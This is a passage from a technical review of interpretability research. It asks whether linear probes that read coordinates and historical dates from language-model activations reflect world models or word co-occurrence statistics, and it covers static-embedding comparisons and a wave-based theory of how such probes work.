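Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to recover the map of the United States from word associations in newspapers. They took samples of three to five million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* and counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph. They used latent semantic analysis to compress these counts to 300 numbers per word. They then measured the similarity between every pair of 50 large cities and placed the cities on a plane with multidimensional scaling, which puts similar items close together.

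The procedure used no coordinates, yet with the *Wall Street Journal* one axis of the sheet correlated with longitude at 0.61 and the other with latitude at 0.32. For the other two newspapers, the correlations were about 0.3 for longitude and 0.4 for latitude. People produced a much more accurate map than the text did. When 28 students from Memphis marked the same cities on a sheet of paper without borders, the average of their marks correlated with the true coordinates at 0.81 and 0.83.

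Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which could make Memphis and Nashville look similar just because "TN" follows both. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore also counted how often city names occurred within a few words of each other in a trillion-word collection of web text. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude, so the newspaper format cannot fully explain the result. But this simpler method needed about 250,000 times as much text.

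Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that multidimensional scaling finds distances but not directions, so a map with north and south swapped would fit just as well. A probe avoids this problem because it is trained on place names paired with their true coordinates.

Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that how often Middle-earth cities occurred together in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted their longitude and latitude on Tolkien's map. They also asked people to locate the cities after either reading the texts or memorising the map, and the two groups gave very similar answers. The word statistics matched the readers' answers better than the map group's. Because Middle-earth is fictional and nobody could have learned its layout by visiting, this cleanly demonstrates that ordinary narrative carries spatial information.

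### Regression on word vectors

The next studies fitted regressions to word vectors, which is nearly the same method as a linear probe. Word2Vec learns such vectors by predicting a word's neighbours. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) used Word2Vec vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities to predict hundreds of facts about them, such as income per head and membership of organisations. The regression predicted latitude and longitude better than any other numerical facts about countries.

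Distances between the vectors correlated only moderately with real distances between cities, at 0.45. After the regression turned the vectors into coordinates, the correlation was 0.88 for cities and 0.49 for countries, all measured on names outside the training data.

The regression on the vectors predicted telephone calling codes well, because neighbouring countries have similar codes. It did worse than guessing the mean on ISO numerical country codes, which roughly follow alphabetical order. Its location errors moved places towards culturally similar ones. It put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, where the Seychelles and Mauritius are, and shifted Central American countries towards South America. A probe that relies on associations should make such errors, because people write about these places in similar terms.

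*Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues, 2017) compared sets of word vectors by how well a ridge regression could predict the locations of cities from them. The paper fitted the regression on 124 cities and tested it on 316 others. The regression predicted three-dimensional positions on a globe instead of latitude and longitude. Random placement would miss by about 10,000 km on average. Predictions from the best vectors, which came from latent semantic analysis of Wikipedia, missed by 1,437 km, and those from the worst missed by 3,776 km.

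Konkol and colleagues checked the worst errors by hand and found that most came from shared names. The vector for "Kobe" mostly reflects the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and the one for "Bismarck" reflects the German chancellor. Static vectors cannot separate these uses, which matters for the comparison with language models below.

### Early language models against Word2Vec

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared Word2Vec with language models. They put the names of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants into short sentences such as "He lives in X" and averaged the last four layers of each model over the name's tokens. They then trained probes on 80% of the cities to predict their coordinates. As a control, they trained the same probes on shuffled coordinates. The table gives the share of the control's error that each probe removed,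 so 0 means no better than the control and 1 means no error.

| Probe | Word2Vec | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Small neural network | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Only BERT-large beat Word2Vec with a linear probe, and no model beat it with the neural network probe. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, small enough to identify the right continent but little more. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the language models had learned limited geography and did not do significantly better than Word2Vec, but they found that larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than smaller ones.

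The comparison has some weaknesses. The Word2Vec vectors were trained on at least 30 times as much text as BERT. Liétard and colleagues also used the same penalty for all the linear probes, although a penalty that suits one model's activations may be too strong for another's. Tuning it for each model could have changed their ranking.

Gurnee and Tegmark knew this literature and answered it in their paper. They wrote that the earlier studies of word statistics covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. About Liétard and colleagues, they said that the result was probably limited by the size of the models, the largest of which had 345 million parameters. (They call this 500 times smaller than Llama-2-70B, but the true ratio is about 200.)

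The point about size was right, since Llama-2 predicts locations far better than those models did, but the rest of the answer is weaker. Gupta and colleagues used well over a thousand cities, and a correlation of 0.88 is not weak. Gurnee and Tegmark also did not fit the same probes to word vectors for the new datasets, which was the obvious check.

### Averaged word vectors on the same names

Barenholtz tested this in 2026 on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures, using their split into training and test names and the same kind of ridge probe. The probes were trained on three public sets of static embeddings with 300 numbers per word. GloVe was trained on six billion words of Wikipedia and news, Word2Vec on about 100 billion words of news, and fastText on Wikipedia and news. For a name of several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors, so the vector for "Caspian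 Sea" was the midpoint between those for "Caspian" and "sea". Barenholtz excluded names if none of their words had a vector, which removed 8% to 15% of the places and 2% to 3% of the people.

| Input to the probe | R², places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

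Averaged GloVe word vectors explain about half the variance, and Llama-2-7B explains most of the rest. When whole countries and centuries were resampled, the 95% intervals for the language models' advantages over GloVe all excluded zero.

The averaged vectors explain half the variance, while Pranjal Garg's predictions from spelling alone scored about 0.6 on both datasets. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Garg tried several learners and kept every name. Still, the averaged vectors do no better than spelling, so much of their score could come from clues in the name, such as a typically French first name. This weakly supports the idea that a probe on Llama-2 recovers what the model has memorised about a particular place.

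An earlier version of Barenholtz's paper seemed to challenge Gurnee and Tegmark more strongly. MPCR Lab's *New Paper*, an announcement by Barenholtz's laboratory, gave R² values of 0.71 to 0.87 for static embeddings on city coordinates and birth years. The earlier version included an analysis of 272 cities, which the current one drops. The locations of famous cities are easy to predict from word vectors because text about them is plentiful and their names are often a single word. R² falls to between 0.50 and 0.59 on tens of thousands of places, which supports Gurnee and Tegmark's criticism of small sets of well-known cities.

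### One vector for each Wikipedia article

Averaging the word vectors in a name gives the same result for two people called John Smith, and it doesn't identify "Kobe" as the city. Llama-2 can often identify the right entity from the whole name. To separate identifying an entity from having information about it, Barenholtz used entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec. This tool fits a vector for each Wikipedia article to predict the words around links to that article and the other articles connected to it by links. An article about a town typically links to its district, its river and the next town, so its vector contains a good deal of information about nearby places.

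Barenholtz matched places to articles by title and people by Wikidata identifier. The following comparison uses only the names that had vectors, which were 89% of the places and 63% of the people.

| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
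| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

The first two rows come from the same text and training procedure, so the difference between them is due to having a vector for the right entity. That vector closes about 60% of the gap to Llama-2-7B for places and almost 90% for year of death. The entity vectors' R² matches Pythia-2.8B's on places and is higher on years. It is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's on years (a difference of 0.01, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.05) but 0.11 lower on places.

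The strongest evidence for the objection is that a fixed list of 300 numbers per person, built from the words and other articles associated with that person's article, dates people about as well as a network with seven billion parameters.

For places, however, whether entity vectors match a language model depends on the measure. Entity vectors and Pythia-2.8B have the same R², but the typical error of the entity vectors is twice as large. Because R² squares the errors, Pythia must put most places much closer to their true position but miss a few by a very large distance, perhaps where it confuses a name or doesn't recognise it. Entity vectors can't make that kind of mistake, but their predictions are imprecise throughout. Half of Llama-2-7B's predictions fall within 758 km of the true position, about a third of the typical error of the entity vectors. Word associations have so far not reproduced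 this precision. Llama-2-7B also orders places within a country somewhat better.

### Removing the associations from the activations

Similar scores don't show that two representations contain the same information. Barenholtz tested the overlap by predicting the activations themselves from the static embeddings. If A is the table of activations and S the table of static vectors for the same names, a ridge regression finds the weights B that make SB as close to A as possible. Each activation then splits into two parts:

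A = SB + (A − SB)

SB is the part of the activation that the static vectors predict, and A − SB is the residual. Barenholtz fitted B on the training names only, then trained new probes on the residual.

The static embeddings predicted a third or less of the variance in the activations, but the probes lost most of their accuracy when that part was removed. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.88 to 0.27–0.39 for latitude and longitude, and from 0.78 to 0.29–0.33 for year of death, depending on the static embeddings used. The pattern was the same for Pythia-2.8B.

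Removing any large part of an activation might make a probe less accurate, so Barenholtz also removed random directions that held the same share of the variance. Fitting a regression might itself lower accuracy, so in a second control Barenholtz assigned the static vectors to the wrong names. Neither control changed the probes' accuracy much, so the drop in accuracy in the main test depends on removing the information the static vectors hold about each particular name.

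As with the removal of countries, a model with real coordinates would also lose much of its score, so the drop doesn't show that Llama-2's map consists mostly of word associations. If a model stored every latitude perfectly and the static vectors predicted half of the variance, R² would drop from 1 to 0.5 with the new probe.

The same reasoning works for an imperfect map. Let q be the share of the variance in latitude that the static vectors predict, and let e again be the variance of the model's errors relative to that of the true latitudes. If those errors are unrelated to the static vectors, a probe on the residual scores

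R² = (1 − q)² / (1 − q + e)

For Llama-2-7B, e is about 0.136 as before, and q lies between 0.47 and 0.59 for the three static embeddings. The table compares the resulting estimates with Barenholtz's measurements.

| Target | R² before removal | R² after, measured | R² after, if the model stored a blurred map or timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.42 |
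| Year of death | 0.78 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.39 |

The measured values are close to what a blurred map would give. The drop shows that the static vectors and the activations share information about location, which their separate scores already implied. It does not show how the model represents that information.

Barenholtz notes that both kinds of vector contain country and century, so the test can't show whether they share anything finer. A further test first removed country or century from the activations, then removed whatever the static vectors could still predict. For Llama-2-7B, this lowered the correlation within countries from 0.55 to 0.46 for latitude and from 0.53 to 0.39 for longitude, while removing random directions of the same size left it almost unchanged. Within centuries, the correlation was weak to begin with and fell from 0.13 to 0.03. So word associations account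 for part of the model's ordering of places within a country and nearly all of its weak ordering of people within a century.

A linear probe can get nearly all the information about place and date in the averaged static word vectors from the language model's activations, but the reverse is not true. When Barenholtz appended the static vectors to the full activations and refitted the probe, R² rose by at most 0.01.

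### The words that go with east and west

Barenholtz also looked for the words that make static vectors informative about location. For each of 15,923 common words, the analysis measured how similar the word's GloVe vector is to the averaged vector of each place name, and correlated this similarity with the place's longitude. The analysis left out country names, nationalities, geographical terms and words that appear in several place names.

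Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings, such as "learnt", "organising", "centred" and "privatisation". Names of western places are closer to the names of American universities ("ucla", "purdue" and "baylor") and to "anaheim", a city in California. This is presumably because English-language writing about Europe, Asia and Africa uses British spelling more often than writing about the United States does. For latitude, the southern words include "mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue". The northern words are a mixture of "theorem", "xerox" and "hastert" (an American politician), which Barenholtz does not try to interpret.

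Some of these words have correlations of up to 0.45 with a coordinate, although none of them gives one directly. They have the strongest correlations among thousands of candidates, so the list illustrates how the signal can arise but doesn't measure it. British spelling is also only a coarse guide to location. It separates the Americas from most of the rest of the world, but is little help in telling whether a town is in Poland or Portugal.

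Barenholtz also removed the directions spanned by groups of words from the GloVe vectors. Removing country names lowered R² by 0.095 for latitude and 0.091 for longitude, compared with 0.032 and 0.055 for random words of similar frequency. Climate words mattered slightly for latitude. Removing words such as "north" and "east" lowered R² no more than removing random words did, so the probe does not depend on texts that state where a place is. In every case the probe kept most of its accuracy. The information is spread thinly over many kinds of words.

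### What the comparison leaves open

The entity vectors had two advantages over the language models. Barenholtz supplied the identity of each place and person, while Llama-2 had to infer it from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore describes them as an existence proof, not a fair competitor to a transformer. They show that fixed associations can give this accuracy once it is known which entity each name refers to.

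Probes also do better on names that have an entity vector. Llama-2-7B's R² for latitude is 0.89 on those names and 0.70 on the others, and every other input shows a similar drop. It is unknown how well entity vectors would work for obscure places and people, because these are the most likely to lack one.

Llama-2-7B is the largest model in the comparison, but Gurnee and Tegmark's best results come from a 70B model. Across all test names, the 70B model's R² is 0.03 higher on places and 0.05 higher on years. If that lead holds for the names with entity vectors, the 70B model would beat the vectors on years as well, though not by much.

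Llama-2 was also trained on over 300 times as much text as GloVe. In Konkol and colleagues' test, the average error of GloVe vectors fell from 2,604 km to 2,044 km when their training text grew from 6 billion to 840 billion words. Some of Llama-2's advantage could therefore come from more training text rather than from computation that static embeddings lack. Barenholtz says that the comparison can't separate the effects of text, architecture and training objective.

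Barenholtz argues that accurate probes cannot distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations, without claiming that language models lack such a model. The results for places and people support this, most clearly for years of death. The comparison does not cover experiments that change activations and observe the effect on the output, because a static embedding has no output.

People also disagree about what a good score for word vectors means. One commenter on the LessWrong post *There is a globe in your LLM* suspected that very simple models would produce something similar from associations between nearby place names, and so took the globe as poor evidence of a world model. But a good score could also mean that word vectors themselves contain a crude map. Karkada and colleagues argue that word vectors and language models get their geometry of time and place from the same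 co-occurrence statistics, and Feuerstein and colleagues still describe dates and places in embeddings as a sign of grounded representations. If they are right, the statistics of text have the shape of a map, so explaining a result by those statistics doesn't rule out a map.

A better test would use places whose associated words suggest the wrong location. Barenholtz recommends such tests but did not run them. Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, for example, is a French territory just off the coast of Newfoundland, with French institutions and the euro. If a probe relies mainly on word associations, its predictions for many such territories should err towards Europe, much as Gupta and colleagues' regression moved Nauru into the Indian Ocean, whereas the errors should not lean that way if the model stores positions.

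## Why can a linear probe read years and coordinates at all?

Llama-2 learned to predict the next token of a text, which does not obviously require it to represent years and places so that a weighted sum gives a date or a latitude. Karkada and colleagues trace this layout to the tendency of words for nearby times or places to occur together in text. They prove that in simple word embedding models this tendency produces wave patterns in the vectors for years and places, and that a linear probe can add up the waves to recover the year or coordinate.

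### From co-occurrence to vectors

Two words co-occur when they appear close together in a text. Karkada and colleagues count pairs of words up to 16 words apart and give closer pairs more weight. P_ij is the share of all counted pairs that consist of words i and j, and P_i is the overall share of word i. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i times P_j. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from that:

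PMI(i, j) = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

Suppose "1914" has a share of 0.001 and "1918" a share of 0.002. By chance they would make up 0.000002 of the pairs. If they actually make up 0.000008, they co-occur four times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. Unrelated words have a PMI of 0, and words that co-occur less often than chance predicts have a negative PMI.

Word2Vec and similar models learn vectors whose dot products approximate these PMIs. (The dot product of two vectors is the sum you get by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results.) Two years with a high PMI therefore get vectors that point in similar directions. With enough numbers per vector, the table of PMIs determines how the vectors lie relative to one another, so we can calculate the principal components from it without training a model.

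The theory then needs one assumption about the table: P_ij = P_i P_j × C(distance). This means that how often two years appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them, so 1801 and 1811 should exceed chance by the same factor as 1901 and 1911. For places, C depends on the distance on the map.

### Why the components are waves

The twelve months are the easiest case because they form a circle. In a made-up table, each month has a PMI of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the months before and after it, and 0 with the rest.

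A principal component of the month vectors is a pattern of twelve values that the table reproduces up to a multiplier. To apply the table to a pattern, replace each month's value with a sum of all the months' values, each weighted by its PMI with that month. Take a wave that completes one cycle per year, so that month m has the value cos(30° × m). Its new value is

cos(30°m) + 0.5 cos(30°(m + 1)) + 0.5 cos(30°(m − 1)) = (1 + cos 30°) cos(30°m)

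The result is the same wave, 1.87 times as large. This works because every month has the same PMI with its neighbours, so shifting the whole calendar by a month changes nothing. It works equally well for a sine wave and for any wave with a whole number of cycles per year, but the multiplier depends on the speed of the wave:

| Cycles per year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
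| Multiplier | 1.87 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |

Neighbouring months have similar values in a slow wave, so they reinforce each other in the sum, while in the fastest wave they have opposite values and cancel. The multiplier sets how much the vectors vary along each component, so the slowest waves become the top principal components. The first two are a cosine and a sine with one cycle per year, so plotting one against the other puts the months on a circle. The next pair has two cycles per year and bends the circle into a saddle shape.

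A year near either end of a historical timeline has neighbours mostly on one side. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for a C that shrinks exponentially with distance, which is roughly what they measured in Wikipedia. The components are still sine and cosine waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The table gives the first four components for a timeline from 1700 to 2020, calculated from their formulas assuming C falls to 37% of its starting value at a distance of 160 years.

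| Component | Cycles from 1700 to 2020 | Share of the variance among the year vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 45% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.56 | 9% |
| 4 | 2.02 | 6% |

The first component rises from the early years to the late ones and dips slightly at the end. The second is high in the middle of the timeline and low at both ends. Together they arrange the years in a horseshoe, and the higher-frequency components add ripples. Several research groups have found this open, rippled curve in language models.

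### How waves add up to a date

No single wave is a straight line, but a weighted sum of waves can come close to one, and a linear probe computes weighted sums. For a position x that runs from −1 to 1 on a circular scale, the weights are

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The sine wave with n cycles accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance of x, which is 61% for the first wave, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The cosines account for none of it, because they have the same value at x and −x, but each takes up a principal component alongside its sine.

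| Sine waves | Principal components | Variance recovered | Typical error, relative to the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 61% | 63% |
| 2 | 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 10 | 20 | 94% | 24% |

Adding components improves the reconstruction of a circular scale slowly because its coordinate has a jump, from 12 back to 1 in the case of months, which smooth waves reproduce badly. An open timeline has no jump. In the example with years from 1700 to 2020, the first component alone recovers 95% of the variance in the year, and adding the third raises this to 99%. These figures depend on how slowly C falls with distance. If C fell within a few years, the first component's share would drop towards 61%.

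For a general scale with D dimensions, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best probe on r principal components shrinks at least as fast as

ε² ~ r^(−1/D)

Here ε² is the share of the variance that the probe leaves unexplained. The proof covers evenly spaced points on scales that wrap around. For time, D is 1, so halving ε² takes twice as many components. For a map, D is 2 and ε² is inversely proportional to the square root of r, so halving it takes four times as many.

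A map needs more components because waves can cross it in any direction. Only waves that run straight north–south help a probe read latitude, and only those that run straight east–west help it read longitude. With waves of up to ten cycles across the map, there are about 314 components (π × 10²), of which ten sine waves help with latitude and ten with longitude. Diagonal waves rank just as high among the principal components.

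The wave account offers another explanation for why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes needed far fewer principal components to put places in order than to get their degrees right. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that the extra weights convert the model's own coordinates into human ones. The extra components may also contain the faster waves, which sharpen a position that the slow waves give only roughly.

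### Evidence from word vectors and larger models

Karkada and colleagues checked the assumption on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and found that, for both months and years, co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with the time between them. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the month test on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average value for each gap in months explained 87% of the variance in the table of month pairs. The predicted positions of the months in the first four components agreed with the actual ones at a cosine of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

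The vectors that Karkada and colleagues made from Wikipedia had the predicted shapes, a loop for months and an open, rippled curve for years. The curve for years also had kinks at the two world wars. One would expect these kinks if co-occurrence shapes the curve, because so many articles discuss the war years that their co-occurrence depends on more than the time between them.

They also fitted linear probes to the vectors for years from 1900 to 2020, using 60 randomly chosen years for training. As the number of components increased, the error on the training years fell about as the theory predicts. The error on the other years rose sharply when the number of components reached the number of training years, and a ridge penalty removed this spike.

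The larger models tested were Google's embedding model EmbeddingGemma and the language model Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma's residual stream, months lay on a loop and years on an open curve, much like those of the word vectors. Both models were also tested on maps with the 48 contiguous US states. A formula based only on the distance between two states predicts components that vary slowly across the country, for instance from east to west. The components of the word vectors, EmbeddingGemma and Gemma looked similar.

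The match for the states is loose. Karkada and colleagues chose the two constants in the distance formula by looking at the results and compared the maps by eye. They left out Gemma's top component for the states because it mainly separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the others. Tokenization also affects the years. Gemma splits numbers into digits, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another.

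### Removing the co-occurrence of months

The circle of months does not come only from how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues replaced the counts for pairs of months with the values expected by chance, which sets their PMI to 0, and left all other counts alone. Vectors with 1,000 numbers each still put the months on a circle in the right order. Karkada and colleagues describe this test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they changed only the counts for those pairs.

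The other words in the vocabulary supply the missing information. "Ski" appears with December more often than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August, so two winter months get similar vectors even if no text ever mentions them together. The table for 25,000 words has 625 million entries, and the test changed only 144 of them. A vector with 1,000 numbers cannot reproduce every entry, so it mostly captures patterns that many words share, such as the season.

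A smaller experiment supports this explanation. With the month pairs still set to chance, a table of the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months. The number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not recover it.

This result matters more for Gurnee and Tegmark's data than the circle of months itself does. Most pairs of villages or medieval bishops never appear together in any text, even when they are close in place or time, so their co-occurrence cannot depend smoothly on distance. But a village shares vocabulary with its region and a bishop with his century, as the experiments with static embeddings showed. These shared words could put rarely mentioned names in order, as "ski" and "beach" did for the months. This is an inference from the month test, because Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and states, which are all common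 words, and not the names of people, artworks or small towns.

### What the proofs leave out

The proofs cover word embedding models, which learn only from co-occurrence. A transformer also uses word order and context. Karkada and colleagues found that "May" sits off the circle of months in Gemma when it appears alone, since it is also a verb. When the prompt makes clear that it is a month, it moves towards its place on the circle through the layers. Their theory does not explain this shift.

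Two findings partly connect this explanation to transformers, though neither proves that the wave patterns must appear in a language model. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models learn simple statistics such as co-occurrence before more complicated ones. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average attention between tokens across a whole body of text correlates strongly with their co-occurrence. If so, attention on average mixes information between the same words that a word embedding model would place close together.

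The simplest version of the theory also assumes the table has no negative multipliers, but the real table has about as many negative as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues give a weaker assumption that avoids this problem. Their figures still use the simple version, which gets the speeds and relative sizes of the waves right but usually not their absolute size.

Waves are also weak evidence about what caused them. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes "phantom oscillations", waves that appear in the principal components of any data that change smoothly over time or space, even when the data don't oscillate. Any model that gives nearby years similar activations would therefore show waves, whatever the reason for the similarity. The kinks at the war years are better evidence that co-occurrence is the cause, because smoothness alone would not produce them.

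Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain the curve by what it lets a model do. They point out that a gently curved arc is enough if a model only needs to read the year by a weighted sum. If the curve bends through more dimensions, a weighted sum can also give other functions of the year, such as its square, which would help a model that needs them.

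*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) attributes ripples to fitting a curve into too few dimensions. Its example is 150 points on a circle, each similar only to its close neighbours. Representing these similarities exactly requires 150 dimensions. Squeezing the points into five dimensions produces a rippled curve, on which similarity falls with distance and then partly recovers. These accounts are compatible with the one based on co-occurrence, since text statistics could produce the curve during training and later layers could then come to rely on its bends.

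### Waves on a sphere

The Earth is a sphere, so a flat map only approximates the positions of places across the whole world. Storan and colleagues extend the theory to a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two points on the sphere, the components are spherical harmonics, the waves that fit on its surface. The three that vary most slowly are the three coordinates of a point in space, so a probe that predicts those coordinates would need only three components.

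The evidence so far comes from the positions of objects in the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) prompted seven open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, with phrases such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They predicted each object's position from only the top eight principal components of the activations, using a regression fitted to all the other objects. At the best layers, R² reached 0.65 to 0.85 and the median error was 12° to 21° in every model except gpt-oss-120b. A flat star chart did not fit the activations. The spherical layout nearly vanished from the top components when the prompts asked about other things, such as an object's age or brightness.

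Storan and colleagues reanalysed these activations and found the predicted harmonics, in the predicted order, in five of the seven models. They also built word vectors from co-occurrence in four old astronomy books totalling only 131,000 tokens. The vectors placed the objects near their true positions, with an average cosine of 0.55, so a small amount of text about neighbouring objects can produce a rough sphere. Nobody appears to have run the same test on places on Earth, and the US states cover too small an area to distinguish a sphere from a flat map.

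### Is the timeline evenly spaced?

Several studies suggest the years are unevenly spaced along the curve. If co-occurrence depended only on the time between two years, the spacing would be even, apart from distortions near the ends of the curve.

Modell and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, to isolate the part of GPT-2 small's activations that represents the years 1900 to 1999. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99 between year and position. But the spacing was roughly logarithmic, with recent years further apart.

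Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. For the ten open models, they also fitted linear probes at each layer to predict the distance between the two years, measured in different ways:

- **Log distance** is the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers. It makes the step from 1525 to 1526 about 1.7 times as long as the step from 2523 to 2524.
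- **Reference distance** uses the logarithm of how far each year lies from 2025. For two years on the same side of 2025, it is the difference between these logarithms, and for years on opposite sides it is their sum.

The reference distance between 2015 and 2024 is 2.3, more than three times the distance of 0.7 between 1825 and 1925.

In the early layers, the probes predicted log distance best. Reference distance became readable in deeper layers, most clearly in the larger models. It replaced log distance in the Qwen2.5 models, but in the larger Llama-3 models the two ended up about equally readable. Li and colleagues conclude that models first encode a year as a number and later as a time relative to a reference point.

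The evidence for a reference year is weaker than the evidence for uneven spacing. Li and colleagues fixed the reference at 2025 instead of estimating it, and reference distance was the best predictor of the similarity ratings for only six of the 12 models. For Llama-3.1-70B, it explained 58% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 49% for log distance. The point where neighbouring years seemed least alike was 2010 for that model and 2024 for GPT-4o. The probes also read the last token of a prompt about two years, so they show what the model computes when it compares the years rather than where it stores each one.

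Training text could supply both the reference point and the stretching. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, prompted models with "In [year] there" and recorded the first year for which a present or future verb was more likely than a past one. Across 13 base models, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. For the OLMo2 models, counting how often each year occurs with each tense in the training text gave similar results.

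The models do not consistently treat one year as the present. After instruction tuning, OLMo2 answered 2023 when asked for the current year. A prompt that gave a different current year changed the answer to this question in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%.

An uneven timeline is compatible with the theory, because the assumption could hold for some other measure of time. For example, if co-occurrence depended on the difference between the logarithms of two years' distances from the present, the components would be waves in logarithmic time. A linear probe could still recover the ordinary year from these components, but would probably need more of them.

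In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested how well a single direction captures the years from 1990 to 2024 in five languages, using the R² of a linear regression from the activations to the year at each layer. In Qwen3, the path from year to year was chaotic at the input. By layer 21 it was nearly straight in English, German and Chinese, but not in Hausa, which has far less text on the web.

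Bhatia and colleagues also computed one measure of straightness for whole dates, covering the year, month, day and separators. Models with higher values tended to answer more questions about dates and times correctly, with a correlation of 0.77 in English, 0.75 in Chinese and 0.10 in Hausa. Of the separate parts, the year generally had the strongest correlation with accuracy, especially in English and Chinese. The researchers note that these are only correlations, so better models could have both straighter dates and better answers.

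A nearly straight path over 35 years could be part of a curve that bends over centuries, because a short stretch of any smooth curve looks almost straight. The result therefore does not show that a model represents all of history along one direction.

All these studies of spacing use years written as numbers, not the dates of named people or events that Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predict. The digits of "1776" place it after "1775", but the name "Cleopatra" contains no date. The logarithmic spacing in early layers may well come from how models handle numbers in general. When Li and colleagues described the same digits as numbers instead of years, log distance predicted the ratings best for nine of the 12 models. Whether recent deaths are also spaced further apart than ancient ones is an open question.

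### Why a sum of waves should fail outside its interval

The wave account suggests why probes fail on periods and continents outside their training range. This explanation is an inference from the theory, and Karkada and colleagues did not test it, because their random split scattered the test years among the training years.

Suppose the model's timeline runs from 1700 to 2020 and a probe uses only the first component from the earlier table, with 0.65 cycles. The probe trains on the years from 1780 to 1940. In that stretch the wave is almost a straight line, and the probe reaches an R² of 0.998. Beyond it, the wave flattens and turns back:

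| True year | 1860 | 1940 | 1984 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted year | 1860 | 1934 | 1947 | 1938 |

The latest date the probe can give is 1947, and it puts 2020 before 1984. These errors don't show up in the training data, because the wave is nearly a straight line between 1780 and 1940.

More components would not reliably solve the problem. Training fits the weights so that the waves add up to a line inside the training interval, but nothing in the fit makes the sum a line outside it. The sum also cannot keep rising with the years, because each wave has a maximum height and the ridge penalty keeps the weights small. A probe for coordinates trained without the Americas has the same problem at the western edge of the map.

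Gaps in the middle are much less of a problem. Slow waves change little over a century, so the training data on both sides largely determine the sum in between. This fits the block holdouts, where the probes interpolated well but extrapolated badly.

A single logarithmic scale would also make a probe misdate the most recent people, but it would keep them in order, as in the earlier example. Waves can reverse the order near the end, as with 1984 and 2020. Plotting predicted against true dates for the people left out of training could show whether the order reverses.

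## Does the model use the dates and locations a probe reads?

An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the dates and locations it reads, so researchers have edited models' activations and checked whether the output changed. It did in most of the experiments on places and years, but it is hard to tell whether an edit changed a date or location specifically or just damaged the activation.

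### Neurons that match the probe

Each layer's MLP has thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a list of input weights and a list of output weights, both as long as the activation. The neuron combines the activation with its input weights to get a single value, multiplies its output weights by that value, and adds the result to the residual stream.

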